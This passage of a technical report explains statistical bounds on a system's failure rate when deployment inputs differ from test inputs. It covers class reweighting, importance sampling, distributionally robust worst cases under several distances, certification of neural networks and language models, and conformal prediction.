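The ratio bound above assumes that the tester draws scenes at random from $P$, which makes the number of snowy scenes random too. But safety engineers often fix the number of tests in each class beforehand. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2017) provides a bound for this case. The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 assumes that tests follow the same distribution as demands in operation. The paper drops that assumption but keeps the standard's others, including independent tests, reliable failure detection, and no observed failures. It also requires every demand to belong to exactly one class.

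Let $Q_i$ be the share of class $i$ in deployment, $n_i$ the number of tests from that class and $r_i$ its unknown failure rate. All tests pass with probability $\prod_i (1-r_i)^{n_i}$. The exact bound is the largest deployment failure rate $\sum_i Q_i r_i$ for which this probability can be at least $\alpha$. With $m$ classes, there are $2^m - 1$ candidate solutions and no simple formula.

Bishop and Povyakalo therefore replace each factor $(1-r_i)^{n_i}$ with $e^{-n_i r_i}$, which is at least as large. This admits more combinations, so it can only raise the bound. The condition becomes $\sum_i n_i r_i \le \ln(1/\alpha)$, which works like a budget. Raising $r_i$ uses up the budget at a rate of $n_i$ and raises the deployment failure rate at a rate of $Q_i$. The deployment rate is therefore highest when the whole budget goes to the class with the largest $Q_i/n_i$, which gives

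$$b = \max_i\left(\frac{Q_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

For the driving controller, this is $(0.5/300) \times 3.00 = 0.5\%$, the same as the ratio bound. In general, the formula multiplies the bound for matching profiles by the largest ratio of deployment share to test share, which Bishop and Povyakalo call the scale factor. They interpret this factor as reducing the number of relevant tests. Here the factor is 5, so only 600 of the 3,000 tests count, made up of all 300 in snow and 300 of those in clear weather. Another 1,200 snow tests without a failure would bring the bound back to 0.1%, but more clear-weather tests would not lower it.

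An earlier formula by Ehrenberger uses the weighted average $\sum_i Q_i(Q_i/n_i)$ instead of the maximum. It gives a bound of 0.28% here, which is too low. A controller that fails in 0.56% of snowy scenes and never in clear weather has a deployment failure rate just above that bound, but it passes all the tests about 19% of the time rather than 5%. Bishop and Povyakalo show that Ehrenberger's formula is valid only if deployment uses some of the classes in proportion to their number of tests and never uses the others.

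### Choosing tests for an uncertain profile

Bishop and Povyakalo's numerical example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only six tests (0.2%) in the rarest class. If deployment has the same mix, the 95% bound is 0.1%. If the rarest class instead makes up 10.2% of deployment, the scale factor is 51 and the approximate formula gives a bound of 5.1%. The exact bound is 4.0%; the approximation is loose here because the rarest class has so few tests.

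Extra tests in rare classes remove most of this sensitivity. To allow for a rise of $\Delta$ in a class's share, the tester adds $N\Delta$ tests of that class, where $N$ is the original total. In the example, adding 300 tests of the rarest class reduces the worst case from about 40 times the original bound to 2.3 times. Adding 300 tests to every class keeps the original bound as long as no share rises by more than ten percentage points, but requires 50% more tests in total.

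An option that requires fewer tests is to run at least five in every class. With 50 very rare classes, that adds at most 250 tests to the 4,600 needed for a 99% bound of 0.1%. But if a class gets only five of 4,600 tests, the bound holds only while that class stays below about 0.1% of deployment.

If the tester knows only that no class exceeds a share $Q_{\max}$, every class needs $(Q_{\max}/b)\ln(1/\alpha)$ tests to support a bound of $b$. With two kinds of weather and an unknown mix, this comes to about 3,000 tests of each. If all 6,000 pass, they support a bound of 0.1% for every possible share of snow. A finite number is enough because the distribution of scenes within each class stays fixed and only the mix of the two classes can change.

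*Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) rescaled a different bound by comparing how often each segment of a program's code runs in testing and in use, which requires access to the program's internals. The bound assumes that the program starts with $N$ faults and that engineers fix each one when it first causes a failure. A fault that causes a failure with probability $\lambda$ per test survives $T$ tests with probability $(1-\lambda)^T$, so it adds at most $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$ to the expected failure rate after those tests. This quantity is always below $1/(eT)$, so the expected failure rate for all $N$ faults is below $N/(eT)$.

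For a new profile, Bishop multiplies this by the average ratio of execution rates, weighted by segment length. He can use the average instead of the maximum because he assumes faults are equally likely in every line of code. The result is an expected value, so a program whose faults all lie in the segment with the highest ratio could exceed it.

Bishop ran a reactor-protection program 10,000 times under each of three input distributions. Testing with uniform inputs and operating with mostly central values multiplied the bound by 0.90. Testing with central values and operating with mostly extreme ones multiplied it by 346, because the code that handles extreme values had hardly run in the tests. As with Bishop and Povyakalo's classes, the least-tested parts determine how sensitive the bound is to a change in the input distribution.

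### What class weights leave out

If a class has no tests, its failure rate could be 100%, so the bound has to include its whole deployment share. For example, if 2% of deployment scenes have fog and no test does, the tester has to add about two percentage points to the 0.5%. To reuse old test results for automated trains, Wiesbrock divides the operating conditions into classes, assigns each a probability, sorts the existing tests into these classes and reweights them. This method needs at least one test in every class with a non-negligible probability, and the tester has to recalculate the significance levels.

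The class weights also don't correct for changes within a class. Suppose 270 of the 300 snow tests have light snow, but all snow in deployment is heavy. The true density ratio for heavy snow is $0.5/0.01 = 50$, so the bound should be about 5%, but the class weights give 0.5%. Wiesbrock recommends dividing classes until all samples in a class are likely to have the same failure rate, though he concedes that testers can hardly do this systematically. Ten yes-or-no conditions already produce 1,024 classes, which leaves about three of the 3,000 tests per class.

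A language model's accuracy can depend even on how a task is worded. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites experiments in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A class such as "billing questions" can therefore have very different failure rates for users who phrase their questions differently.

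Errors in the weights matter less when the classes have similar failure rates. With two classes, an error of $\Delta$ in one class's share changes the estimated deployment failure rate by $\Delta$ times the difference between the two rates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weights a model's results by the share of each kind of task, assuming that every task starts in a fresh session. Zhao reports that in this paper's evaluation, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test set and 55.2% on another. Moving ten percentage points of the mix from one of these tasks to the other would change its overall accuracy by 3.6 points.

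Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, found a smaller effect in a system that uses three language models to extract hazard warnings for chemicals. When they let the share of substances with a single warning range from 5% to 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the interval for the system's failure rate widened from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points. Most of that width still came from the limited test evidence, which covered only nine substances. A tester who knows only that the deployment distribution is within some distance of the test distribution has no fixed weights and needs a bound for the worst case within that distance.

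### Drawing harder tests on purpose

A tester who can compute the density of $Q$, as in a simulator, can also draw tests from a distribution $P$ that makes failures more common and then reweight the results to match $Q$. This method, called importance sampling, uses the same identity as before, but the tester now chooses $P$ to reduce the number of tests needed.

Suppose the controller fails only in a region that makes up 1% of deployment, and fails there 10% of the time, so its overall failure rate is 0.1%. With 3,000 tests drawn from $Q$, the tester expects three failures, and the estimate has a standard error of 58% of the true value. If the tester instead draws half the tests from this region and half from $Q$, about 50.5% of all tests fall in the region, and each of those has a weight of $0.01/0.505$, or about 0.02. The tester then expects about 150 failures, and the standard error drops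 to 8% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need over 50 times as many tests for the same precision.

Finding such a region can be hard. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) uses a chain of distributions that lead from ordinary conditions towards failures. The method estimates the ratio between each neighbouring pair and multiplies the ratios, so six ratios of about one in ten can give a failure rate of one in a million. It takes the simulator's distribution as given, which means that "all failures are in the modeled domain by definition".

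The Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to weighted results, because they are no longer simple passes and failures. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, prove a bound that does. They draw a fraction $a$ of the tests from a distribution $S$ concentrated on suspected failures and the rest from $Q$, which limits every weight:

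$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{a\,S(x) + (1-a)\,Q(x)} \le \frac{1}{1-a} = W.$$

Let $Z_i$ be the weight of test $i$ if it fails and 0 if it passes, with sample mean $\bar Z$ and sample variance $\hat V$. Dividing each $Z_i$ by $W$ gives a number between 0 and 1, to which they apply a known inequality for averages of such numbers. With confidence $1-\alpha$,

$$p_Q \le \bar Z + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V \ln(2/\alpha)}{N}} + \frac{7W\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(N-1)}.$$

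If the variance is close to zero, the gap between the bound and the true rate shrinks roughly as $1/N$, compared with $1/\sqrt{N}$ for ordinary sampling. Dietrich and colleagues observed nearly these two rates in a simulation of cruise control, where a car must brake to avoid hitting the one in front. They also simulated a quadrotor whose true failure rate was about 1.37%. With a million runs and a permitted error probability of one in a million, the weighted bound was 1.38% and the ordinary binomial bound was 1.43%.

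The last term of the inequality is large when the sample is small. In the example with 3,000 tests, where $W = 2$, a typical bound at 95% confidence is $0.10\% + 0.02\% + 0.57\% \approx 0.7\%$. A tester who drew all 3,000 tests from $Q$ and saw three failures would report a bound of 0.26%. By these formulas, the weighted bound becomes the lower of the two only after about 150,000 tests. Some of this looseness is unavoidable, because a valid bound has to allow for failures outside the suspected region. Only about 1,500 of the 3,000 tests fall there, and even if all of them pass, they can't support a bound below about 0.2%.

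### Missed failures and exploding weights

Importance sampling can badly underestimate the failure rate if the tester overlooks one way of failing. Suppose a controller fails whenever a disturbance, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, is above 3 or below −3. The true failure rate is 0.27%. A tester who knows only about the upper failures draws disturbances from a normal distribution centered at 3 instead of 0. About half of these tests fail, and the weighted estimate settles near 0.135%, half the true rate. Draws below −3 would correct the estimate, since each has a weight above 700,000, but only about one draw in a billion lands there.

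*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves that in cases like this the estimate is very likely to look precise but be too low. In one of the paper's experiments, a standard method found one of two failure regions and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, though its estimated relative error was often below 5%. The paper's own method gives an upper bound on the failure rate, assuming that any scene more extreme than a failing one also fails. A simpler precaution is to draw half the tests from $Q$. In the example with disturbances, 3,000 tests would then include about two of the overlooked failures, each with a weight of about 2.

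For language models, testers can fix a prompt and vary the answers instead. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that draws answers from a second model and weights them by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. The second model must be able to produce every answer the tested model can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) adds that it is also a problem if the second model gives some of these answers a very small probability, since the few that are drawn then have extreme weights.

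Weights can become very large when inputs have many features, even if the tester has overlooked nothing. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that accurate estimation generally takes about $e^{D}$ samples, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln w(x)$ over inputs drawn from $Q$. For independent features, the divergences add, so the required sample sizes multiply. If deployment shifts a normally distributed feature by one standard deviation, $D$ is 0.5. If it shifts 20 independent features this way, the tester needs about 22,000 tests, and if it shifts 40, about 485 million.

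For rare failures, the relevant divergence is from the tests to the deployment distribution restricted to failures, according to *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026). A tester can therefore ignore differences irrelevant to failures, but has to know which those are. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) points out that the estimator's variance can be infinite even when $D$ is finite, because a few enormous weights dominate it. The density ratio for shifted normal features has no maximum, so the ratio bound is not finite, however many tests pass. Mixing in draws from $Q$ would cap the weights, but a tester reusing old results may have none.

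## The worst case over all distributions within a set distance

A tester who can't limit the density ratio may still be willing to assume that the deployment distribution is close to the test distribution overall. This tester chooses a measure of distance $D$ and a radius $r$, and looks for the highest failure rate under any distribution within that radius:

$$\sup_{Q:\,D(Q,P)\le r} p_Q.$$

Finding this worst case is a problem in distributionally robust optimisation. Herbert Scarf introduced the idea in 1958 for deciding how much stock to hold when demand is uncertain. The usual aim is to find the decision with the best worst case, but someone testing a finished system has no decision to make and needs only the worst case. The resulting bound holds for every distribution within the chosen radius, but the tester has to choose that radius by other means.

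### Why pass and fail results are enough

For a large group of distances called f-divergences, the worst case depends only on the test failure rate. An f-divergence averages a function of the density ratio over the test distribution:

$$D_f(Q,P) = \sum_x P(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right).$$

The function $f$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and $f(1)=0$. Each choice of $f$ gives a different distance.

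Write $p$ for the test failure rate and take any distribution $Q$ with failure rate $q$. Its density ratios average $q/p$ over the failing inputs and $(1-q)/(1-p)$ over the safe ones. Now replace every ratio with the average for its group. The failure rate is still $q$, and because $f$ is convex, the distance has not increased. The cheapest way to raise the failure rate is therefore to make all failing inputs more likely by one common factor and all safe inputs less likely by another. The worst-case rate is the largest $q$ for which

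$$p\, f\!\left(\frac{q}{p}\right) + (1-p)\, f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right) \le r.$$

The search over all distributions of prompts or traffic scenes reduces to finding one number. This number depends on the system only through $p$, so black-box access that reveals only passes and failures is enough. The bound is also exact, because some distribution in the family reaches it whenever the test failure rate is above zero, regardless of which inputs fail.

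### Four distances at a failure rate of 0.1%

For total variation distance, $f(s)$ is $\tfrac12|s-1|$ and the worst-case rate is $p + r$, as in the bound from domain adaptation. With $p = 0.1\%$ and a radius of $r = 0.01$, this gives 1.1%.

For the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose unit is the nat, the worst-case rate solves

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = r.$$

This equation has no closed solution, but a computer solves it at once. At 0.01 nats the answer is 0.82%.

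The chi-squared divergence is the variance of the density ratio over inputs drawn from $P$. If this divergence is at most $r$, the worst-case rate is $p + \sqrt{r\,p(1-p)}$, which comes to 0.42%.

The squared Hellinger distance is 1 minus the Bhattacharyya coefficient, $\sum_x \sqrt{P(x)Q(x)}$, which measures how much two distributions overlap. Here the worst-case rate is

$$q = \left(\sqrt{p}\,(1-r) + \sqrt{1-p}\,\sqrt{r(2-r)}\right)^2,$$

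or 2.97%.

A radius of 0.01 allows different shifts under each distance, so these four results do not show that the chi-squared divergence gives the best guarantee. Suppose snow appears in 10% of test scenes and 15% of deployment scenes, and the distribution of scenes within each kind of weather stays the same. For each distance, the table gives the smallest radius that covers this shift and the bound at that radius, again for a test failure rate of 0.1%.

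| Distance | Bound at radius 0.01 | Radius that covers the snow shift | Bound at that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 0.42% | 0.028 | 0.63% |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.82% | 0.012 | 0.92% |
| Total variation | 1.10% | 0.050 | 5.10% |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.97% | 0.0029 | 1.15% |

The Hellinger distance gives the highest bound when all the radii are equal, but total variation gives by far the highest when each radius is set to include the snow shift. A tester who knows that no scene becomes more than 1.5 times as likely can multiply the 0.1% failure rate by 1.5 and report a bound of 0.15%. All these bounds are valid, but the higher ones also cover many distributions quite unlike the snow shift, including some that concentrate the change on the failures.

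Definitions also vary between papers. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) puts a factor of ½ in the chi-squared divergence, so a radius of 0.01 in that paper corresponds to 0.02 in this report and gives a bound of 0.55%.

### Using the test results

The tester doesn't know $p$, but each worst-case rate rises with $p$, so the tester can substitute an upper confidence bound on $p$. Whenever that bound is correct, the resulting bound for the whole family is correct too, so the confidence stays at 95%. For 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on $p$ is 0.0998%, so the figures above hardly change. One failure in 3,000 tests raises the chi-squared bound from 0.42% to 0.55% and the total variation bound from 1.10% to 1.16%.

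A tester can also start with a target failure rate for every distribution in the family and work out how low the rate must be under the central distribution to meet it. Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia (2024) study this required rate, the "perturbed risk level", in *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems*. Robust conformal prediction corrects its threshold in a similar way.

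Suppose the target is a failure rate of at most 0.1% for every distribution within a radius of 0.01 of the test distribution. With the chi-squared divergence, the failure rate on the test distribution must be below 0.0084%, which takes about 36,000 tests without a failure to show at 95% confidence. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, it must be below 1.7 in 100 million, which takes about 180 million such tests. With total variation or the Hellinger distance, no number of tests is enough.

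To compare distances fairly, Heinlein and his co-authors made each one cover the same set of distributions instead of using the same radius. They took 25 normal distributions with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. For each distance, they found the smallest family around a normal distribution that contained all 25, then calculated the failure rate required under the central distribution to meet a target of 1% across the family. The required rate was 0.49% for a limit on the density ratio, 0.03% for the chi-squared divergence, and zero to four decimal places for the other three distances. The density ratio lost its advantage only for targets above 40%.

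This result depends on a suitable central distribution. The density ratio is finite only if the central distribution has tails at least as long as those of every distribution it must cover. The best choice here had a standard deviation of 2.03. Testers who choose their own test distribution can often make its tails long enough by sampling extreme conditions more often than they expect them to occur in use.

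### Inputs that cannot occur in testing

Suppose no test scene can contain fog. Any distribution with some fog is then infinitely far from $P$ in Kullback–Leibler or chi-squared divergence, so a family of any finite radius leaves it out. Under total variation, a deployment with 1% fog is only 0.01 away. *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, a 2019 survey, calls it "popping" when an event with no probability under the central distribution receives some in the worst case.

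The difference comes from how fast $f$ grows, specifically from the limit of $f(s)/s$ for large $s$. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* explains that this limit acts as a penalty for moving probability onto inputs that $P$ excludes. The limit is infinite for the Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared divergences, but finite for total variation and the Hellinger distance.

If a family admits such inputs, its bound must allow for all of them failing. With a radius of 0.01, these untestable inputs can make up as much as 1% of deployment under total variation and 1.99% under the squared Hellinger distance, so the bound cannot fall below those values regardless of the number of tests. The table gives the bounds at 95% confidence if every test passes.

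| Clean tests | Chi-squared | Kullback–Leibler | Total variation | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.42% | 0.82% | 1.10% | 2.97% |
| 30,000 | 0.11% | 0.38% | 1.01% | 2.28% |
| 300,000 | 0.03% | 0.23% | 1.00% | 2.08% |
| 3 million | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.00% | 2.02% |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1.99% |

The Kullback–Leibler bound approaches zero as the number of tests grows, but a thousand times as many tests reduce it only about fivefold. Raising a small failure rate from $p$ to $q$ requires a divergence of roughly $q\ln(q/p)$ nats, and the logarithm grows slowly as $p$ falls. Very rare failures can therefore become many times more common with very little divergence.

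*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) proves a result of this kind about forecasts of the worst loss in a large number of uses. In its construction, losses in testing follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so one use in a million has a loss above 13.8. In deployment, two uses in a million have losses drawn from the same distribution shifted upwards, for example by 18.8. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the testing and deployment distributions is then below 0.00002 nats. But the loss exceeded by one use in a million rises from 13.8 to at least 18.8, and losses above 18.8 become about 300 times as common.

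A bound without a floor isn't necessarily safer to rely on. If fog does occur in deployment, the smaller bound obtained with the Kullback–Leibler divergence doesn't apply. Inputs that are rare in testing raise the same problem as inputs the test distribution never produces. In the earlier example, snow rises from 1 in 10,000 test scenes to half of all deployment scenes. That shift is a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 3.9 nats, a total variation distance of 0.50 and a squared Hellinger distance of 0.29, so a family of radius 0.01 under any of these measures excludes the deployment distribution.

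### Wasserstein families

All f-divergences ignore how similar two inputs are. For example, if one tester draws speeds from a continuous range and another rounds the same speeds to whole kilometres per hour, the two distributions are as far apart as possible in total variation and Hellinger distance, and their Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) criticises the Kullback–Leibler divergence for this and instead uses distances based on how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

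The best known of these is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. For the rounded speeds it is only 0.25 km/h. A Wasserstein family can contain inputs that never occur in testing, but moving probability to distant inputs uses more of the allowed distance than moving the same amount to nearby ones. Its worst cases can also look more plausible. In an example about uncertain demand, *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) found that an f-divergence gave a worst-case distribution in disconnected pieces, while the Wasserstein distance gave one with a more realistic shape.

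The worst case for a failure event follows from a simple strategy. To raise the failure rate with a limited amount of movement, start with the safe inputs closest to failing and push them over the edge, then continue outwards until the movement is used up. Let $d(x)$ be the distance from input $x$ to the nearest failing input. Blanchet and Murthy show that, for typical continuous distributions,

$$\sup_{Q} p_Q = P\big(d(x) \le u\big), \qquad \text{where } \mathbb{E}_P\big[d(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{d(x)\le u\}\big] = r.$$

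The worst-case rate is the probability of an enlarged failure region under the test distribution. To calculate it, the tester needs to know each input's distance to failure, which they can't learn from a pass or fail result.

Two simple controllers illustrate the difficulty. Both are tested at speeds drawn uniformly from 0 to 100 km/h, both fail in 0.1% of tests, and the radius is 0.01 km/h. The first fails above 99.9 km/h. Its worst-case distribution moves speeds up to 1.41 km/h below that limit to just above it, which raises the failure rate to 1.5%. The second fails in 1,000 narrow bands spread evenly over the range, so every speed is within 0.05 km/h of a failure. Its worst-case failure rate at the same radius is 63%, and could reach 100% if the bands were narrower and more numerous.

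A Wasserstein guarantee therefore needs a metric on inputs and some knowledge of how quickly the system's behaviour changes with the input. Speeds and distances have a natural metric, but how far apart two prompts are is much less clear. Many methods use a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Computing this constant exactly is intractable in general for common neural networks, and a loose estimate makes the guarantee loose too.

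### A bound for large neural networks

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022) avoid these requirements in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* by using the Hellinger distance. They represent a distribution as a vector of the square roots of its probabilities. This vector has length 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, and the Bhattacharyya coefficient of two distributions is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A Hellinger family contains all distributions whose vectors are within a fixed angle of the vector for $P$.

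Their proof uses the matrix of inner products between three vectors: one for $P$, one for $Q$, and the vector for $P$ with each entry multiplied by the loss on that input. The determinant of such a matrix can't be negative, which limits how far the average loss under $Q$ can be from the average under $P$. The theorem covers any loss between 0 and a known maximum, and needs only the mean and variance of the loss in testing. For a failure rate, with $\rho^2$ as the radius in squared Hellinger distance, it becomes

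$$p_Q \le p + 2(1-\rho^2)\sqrt{\rho^2(2-\rho^2)}\,\sqrt{p(1-p)} + \rho^2(2-\rho^2)(1-2p).$$

This is the Hellinger formula from above, multiplied out, and it holds for $\rho^2 \le 1-\sqrt{p}$. With $p = 0.1\%$ and $\rho^2 = 0.01$, the three terms are 0.10%, 0.88% and 1.99%. Two thirds of the bound comes from the last term, which hardly depends on the test results.

For finite samples, Weber et al. bound the mean and the variance separately, using inequalities that hold for any bounded loss. Inserting these into the theorem gives a bound of 5.8% for 3,000 clean tests at 95% confidence. A tester with pass-or-fail results can instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound for $p$ and report 2.97%.

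In their largest experiment, Weber and colleagues certified EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, with 99% confidence on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They describe this as the first guarantee of its kind at that scale that is non-vacuous, meaning that it excludes at least some error rates. They also certified a smaller image classifier and two language models, one on 2,000 Yelp reviews and the other on 10,000 examples of logical inference between sentences.

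This bound works much better for ordinary classification errors than for rare safety failures. If a classifier is wrong on 16% of test images, a squared Hellinger radius of 0.01 raises the upper bound on its error rate to 27.6%, which is less than double. The same radius raises a failure rate of 0.1% to about 3%, a thirtyfold increase.

To compare the bound with actual shifts, Weber and colleagues randomly changed the mix of classes in two of the datasets 100,000 times, sometimes adding classes the model had never seen. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits and were clearly below the upper one. Random changes rarely produce the worst case, and the Hellinger family also includes shifts that don't involve the mix of classes.

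In another experiment the bound was nearly exact. The digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red, and a classifier learned to tell the two groups apart by colour alone. Weber and his co-authors then swapped the colours in a growing share of the images. If $\gamma$ is the share with the original colours, the squared Hellinger distance is $1-\sqrt{\gamma}$. For a classifier with no errors in testing, the formula gives a bound of $1-\gamma$, which is the share of swapped images. A classifier that gets all the swapped images wrong therefore reaches the bound. Those images could not occur in testing, so the experiment is a practical example of the floor in the table above.

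They also compared their Hellinger bound with two Wasserstein guarantees on artificial data, using networks small enough for all three methods. The shift moved every input by the same amount. One Wasserstein guarantee quickly became vacuous as the shift grew, and both became looser for wider or deeper networks. Network size barely affected the Hellinger bound because it uses only the mean and variance of the loss.

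A more serious limit is that the distance grows with the number of input features that shift. For normally distributed features, a squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 corresponds to moving one feature by 0.28 standard deviations, or 20 independent features by 0.06 each. If all 20 move by a full standard deviation, the squared distance is 0.92 and the bound is above 99%. The distance is also hard to estimate. Weber and colleagues note that if only the inputs shift, a tester could in principle estimate it from deployment inputs without judging any outputs, but they consider this largely an open problem in practice.

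Later work applies the approach to other settings. *C-RAG* (2024) uses Weber and colleagues' result to bound the risk of a bad answer under distribution shift when a language model looks up documents before answering. This bound also needs only the mean and variance of a loss measured on the original distribution. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (2024) considers a network of clients, such as hospitals, that each have their own data, and a shift in which kinds of client use the model. The method finds the worst reweighting of the clients' results within an f-divergence family, and its bound approaches the ordinary one as the number of clients grows and the radius shrinks.

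### Methods that use the network's weights

Testers who can read a network's weights can use other families of distributions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (Kishida, 2025) covers all input distributions with a given mean and covariance. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%, with the percentage chosen by the tester. The method turns the network's layers into constraints on a matrix with a row for each neuron, which limits it to small networks. Kishida applied it to a controller with three hidden neurons and a digit classifier with 32. In simulations with images of the digit 6, the classifier made no errors on normally distributed inputs but misread 5.7% of inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution meant to have the same mean and covariance.

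In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) describe a way to compute guaranteed limits on the probability that a network's output is safe. They start from upper and lower limits on the probabilities of each input feature's values and on how the features depend on one another, then carry these limits through the network layer by layer. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and they have not yet implemented the method.

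An earlier method scales further but gives weak guarantees. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues, 2021) verified how well a network recognises unfamiliar images under every noise distribution in a set. It raised the guaranteed score from 5% to 23%, where random guessing scores 50%.

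## Conformal prediction and its extensions to shifted inputs

Most of the bounds so far use only whether each run passed. A simulated drive also produces numbers, such as the smallest gap between the car and any pedestrian. Vladimir Vovk, Glenn Shafer and others developed conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses such numbers from past runs to set a limit that the next run has a chosen probability of staying within. It needs no model of the system or its inputs, but the next run has to come from the same source as the past ones.

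### The threshold and its proof

The tester first chooses a score that is higher when a run goes worse. For the driving controller, let the score be minus the smallest gap in metres. A run in which the car comes within 2 m of a pedestrian then scores −2, and a closer approach scores higher. The tester draws $K$ inputs from $P$, runs the system on them and sorts the scores. These runs are the calibration data. If the next score may exceed the threshold with probability at most $\delta$, the threshold $C$ is the $m$-th smallest calibration score, where

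$$m = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. The score $R_0$ of the next run then satisfies

$$\Pr(R_0 \le C) \ge 1-\delta.$$

The proof in Lindemann and colleagues' survey uses only ranks. It sorts the next score together with the $K$ calibration scores. All $K+1$ runs come from the same distribution, so the next score is equally likely to take any of the $K+1$ places, and it is among the $m$ lowest with probability $m/(K+1)$, which is at least $1-\delta$. In that case, at most $m-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the $m$-th smallest calibration score. Ties can only raise the probability. Without ties, the coverage (the probability that the next score stays within the threshold) is also at most $1-\delta+1/(K+1)$, so the threshold is barely higher than necessary.

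With 999 runs and $\delta = 0.1\%$, $m$ is 999 and the threshold is the highest score. If the closest approach in those runs was 0.4 metres, the tester predicts a gap of at least 0.4 metres in the next run. With fewer than 999 runs, $m$ is larger than $K$ and there is no finite threshold. In general, a finite threshold requires at least $(1-\delta)/\delta$ runs.

When a score measures prediction error, as many do, the tester must train the predictor on runs other than the ones being scored, because its errors on its own training data would be unusually small. Split conformal prediction is named for this separation. Full conformal prediction avoids the separation but has to retrain the predictor for every possible outcome of the next run.

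### What "distribution-free" means

Statisticians call this guarantee distribution-free because the proof holds for any $P$. The runs only have to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. For example, scenes drawn without replacement from a fixed log are exchangeable even though they are not independent, since each draw affects what is left for the next.

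However, the next run must be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and a change in the input distribution breaks this condition. For example, the controller that fails in every scene with snow encounters snow in 1 of 10,000 test scenes but in half of deployment scenes. A tester who draws 999 calibration runs has about a 90% chance of seeing no snow. The threshold is then a gap seen in dry conditions, and about half of deployment runs violate it instead of 0.1%.

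Much smaller shifts can also make prediction intervals unreliable. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) computed 95% prediction intervals for nine public datasets, using 50 random splits of each into training, calibration and test data. They then reweighted the test data towards one end of the direction in which the inputs varied most. Even under mild reweighting, the intervals often contained the true value much less than 95% of the time. Cauchois and colleagues point out that splitting a dataset at random makes the parts exchangeable, so the usual validation overestimates how well the intervals will perform in future use.

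Coverage is also an average over inputs. The controller above could have 99.99% coverage under $P$ and still fail in every snowy scene. Lindemann and colleagues note that a guarantee for each input separately is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible inputs. A common partial remedy is to divide each prediction error by an estimate of how large errors usually are for that input. The limits then widen where predictions are unreliable, though the guarantee remains an average.

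### Average coverage and the coverage of one threshold

The probability $1-\delta$ is over the random draw of both the calibration runs and the next run, so statisticians call the guarantee marginal. A tester who calibrates once and then uses the same threshold for a year needs to know that threshold's miss rate, the probability that a new score exceeds it.

If the threshold is the highest of 999 calibration scores, the miss rate averages 0.1% over repeated calibrations but varies widely between them. The miss rate is above 0.1% exactly when all 999 scores fall below the level that only the worst 0.1% of runs exceed, which happens with probability $0.999^{999}$, or about 37%. The miss rate is above 0.3% in about 5% of calibrations.

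More runs do not solve this if the tester keeps using the marginal rule. With 3,000 runs, the rule selects the third-highest score, and the miss rate exceeds 0.1% in 42% of calibrations. The excess is usually smaller than with fewer runs because the miss rate varies less around its average.

Lindemann and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated robot that has to visit two places it can locate only through noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two location errors, and the target coverage is 95%. Over 500 repetitions, average coverage was 96.3% with 100 calibration runs, 94.7% with 500 and 95.7% with 1,000. For a single calibration, the theoretical standard deviation of coverage is about 2.1 percentage points with 100 runs and 0.7 with 1,000.

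A calibration-conditional guarantee controls this variation with a second probability:

$$\Pr_{\text{calibration}}\big(\Pr(R_0 \le \bar C) \ge 1-\delta\big) \ge 1-\beta.$$

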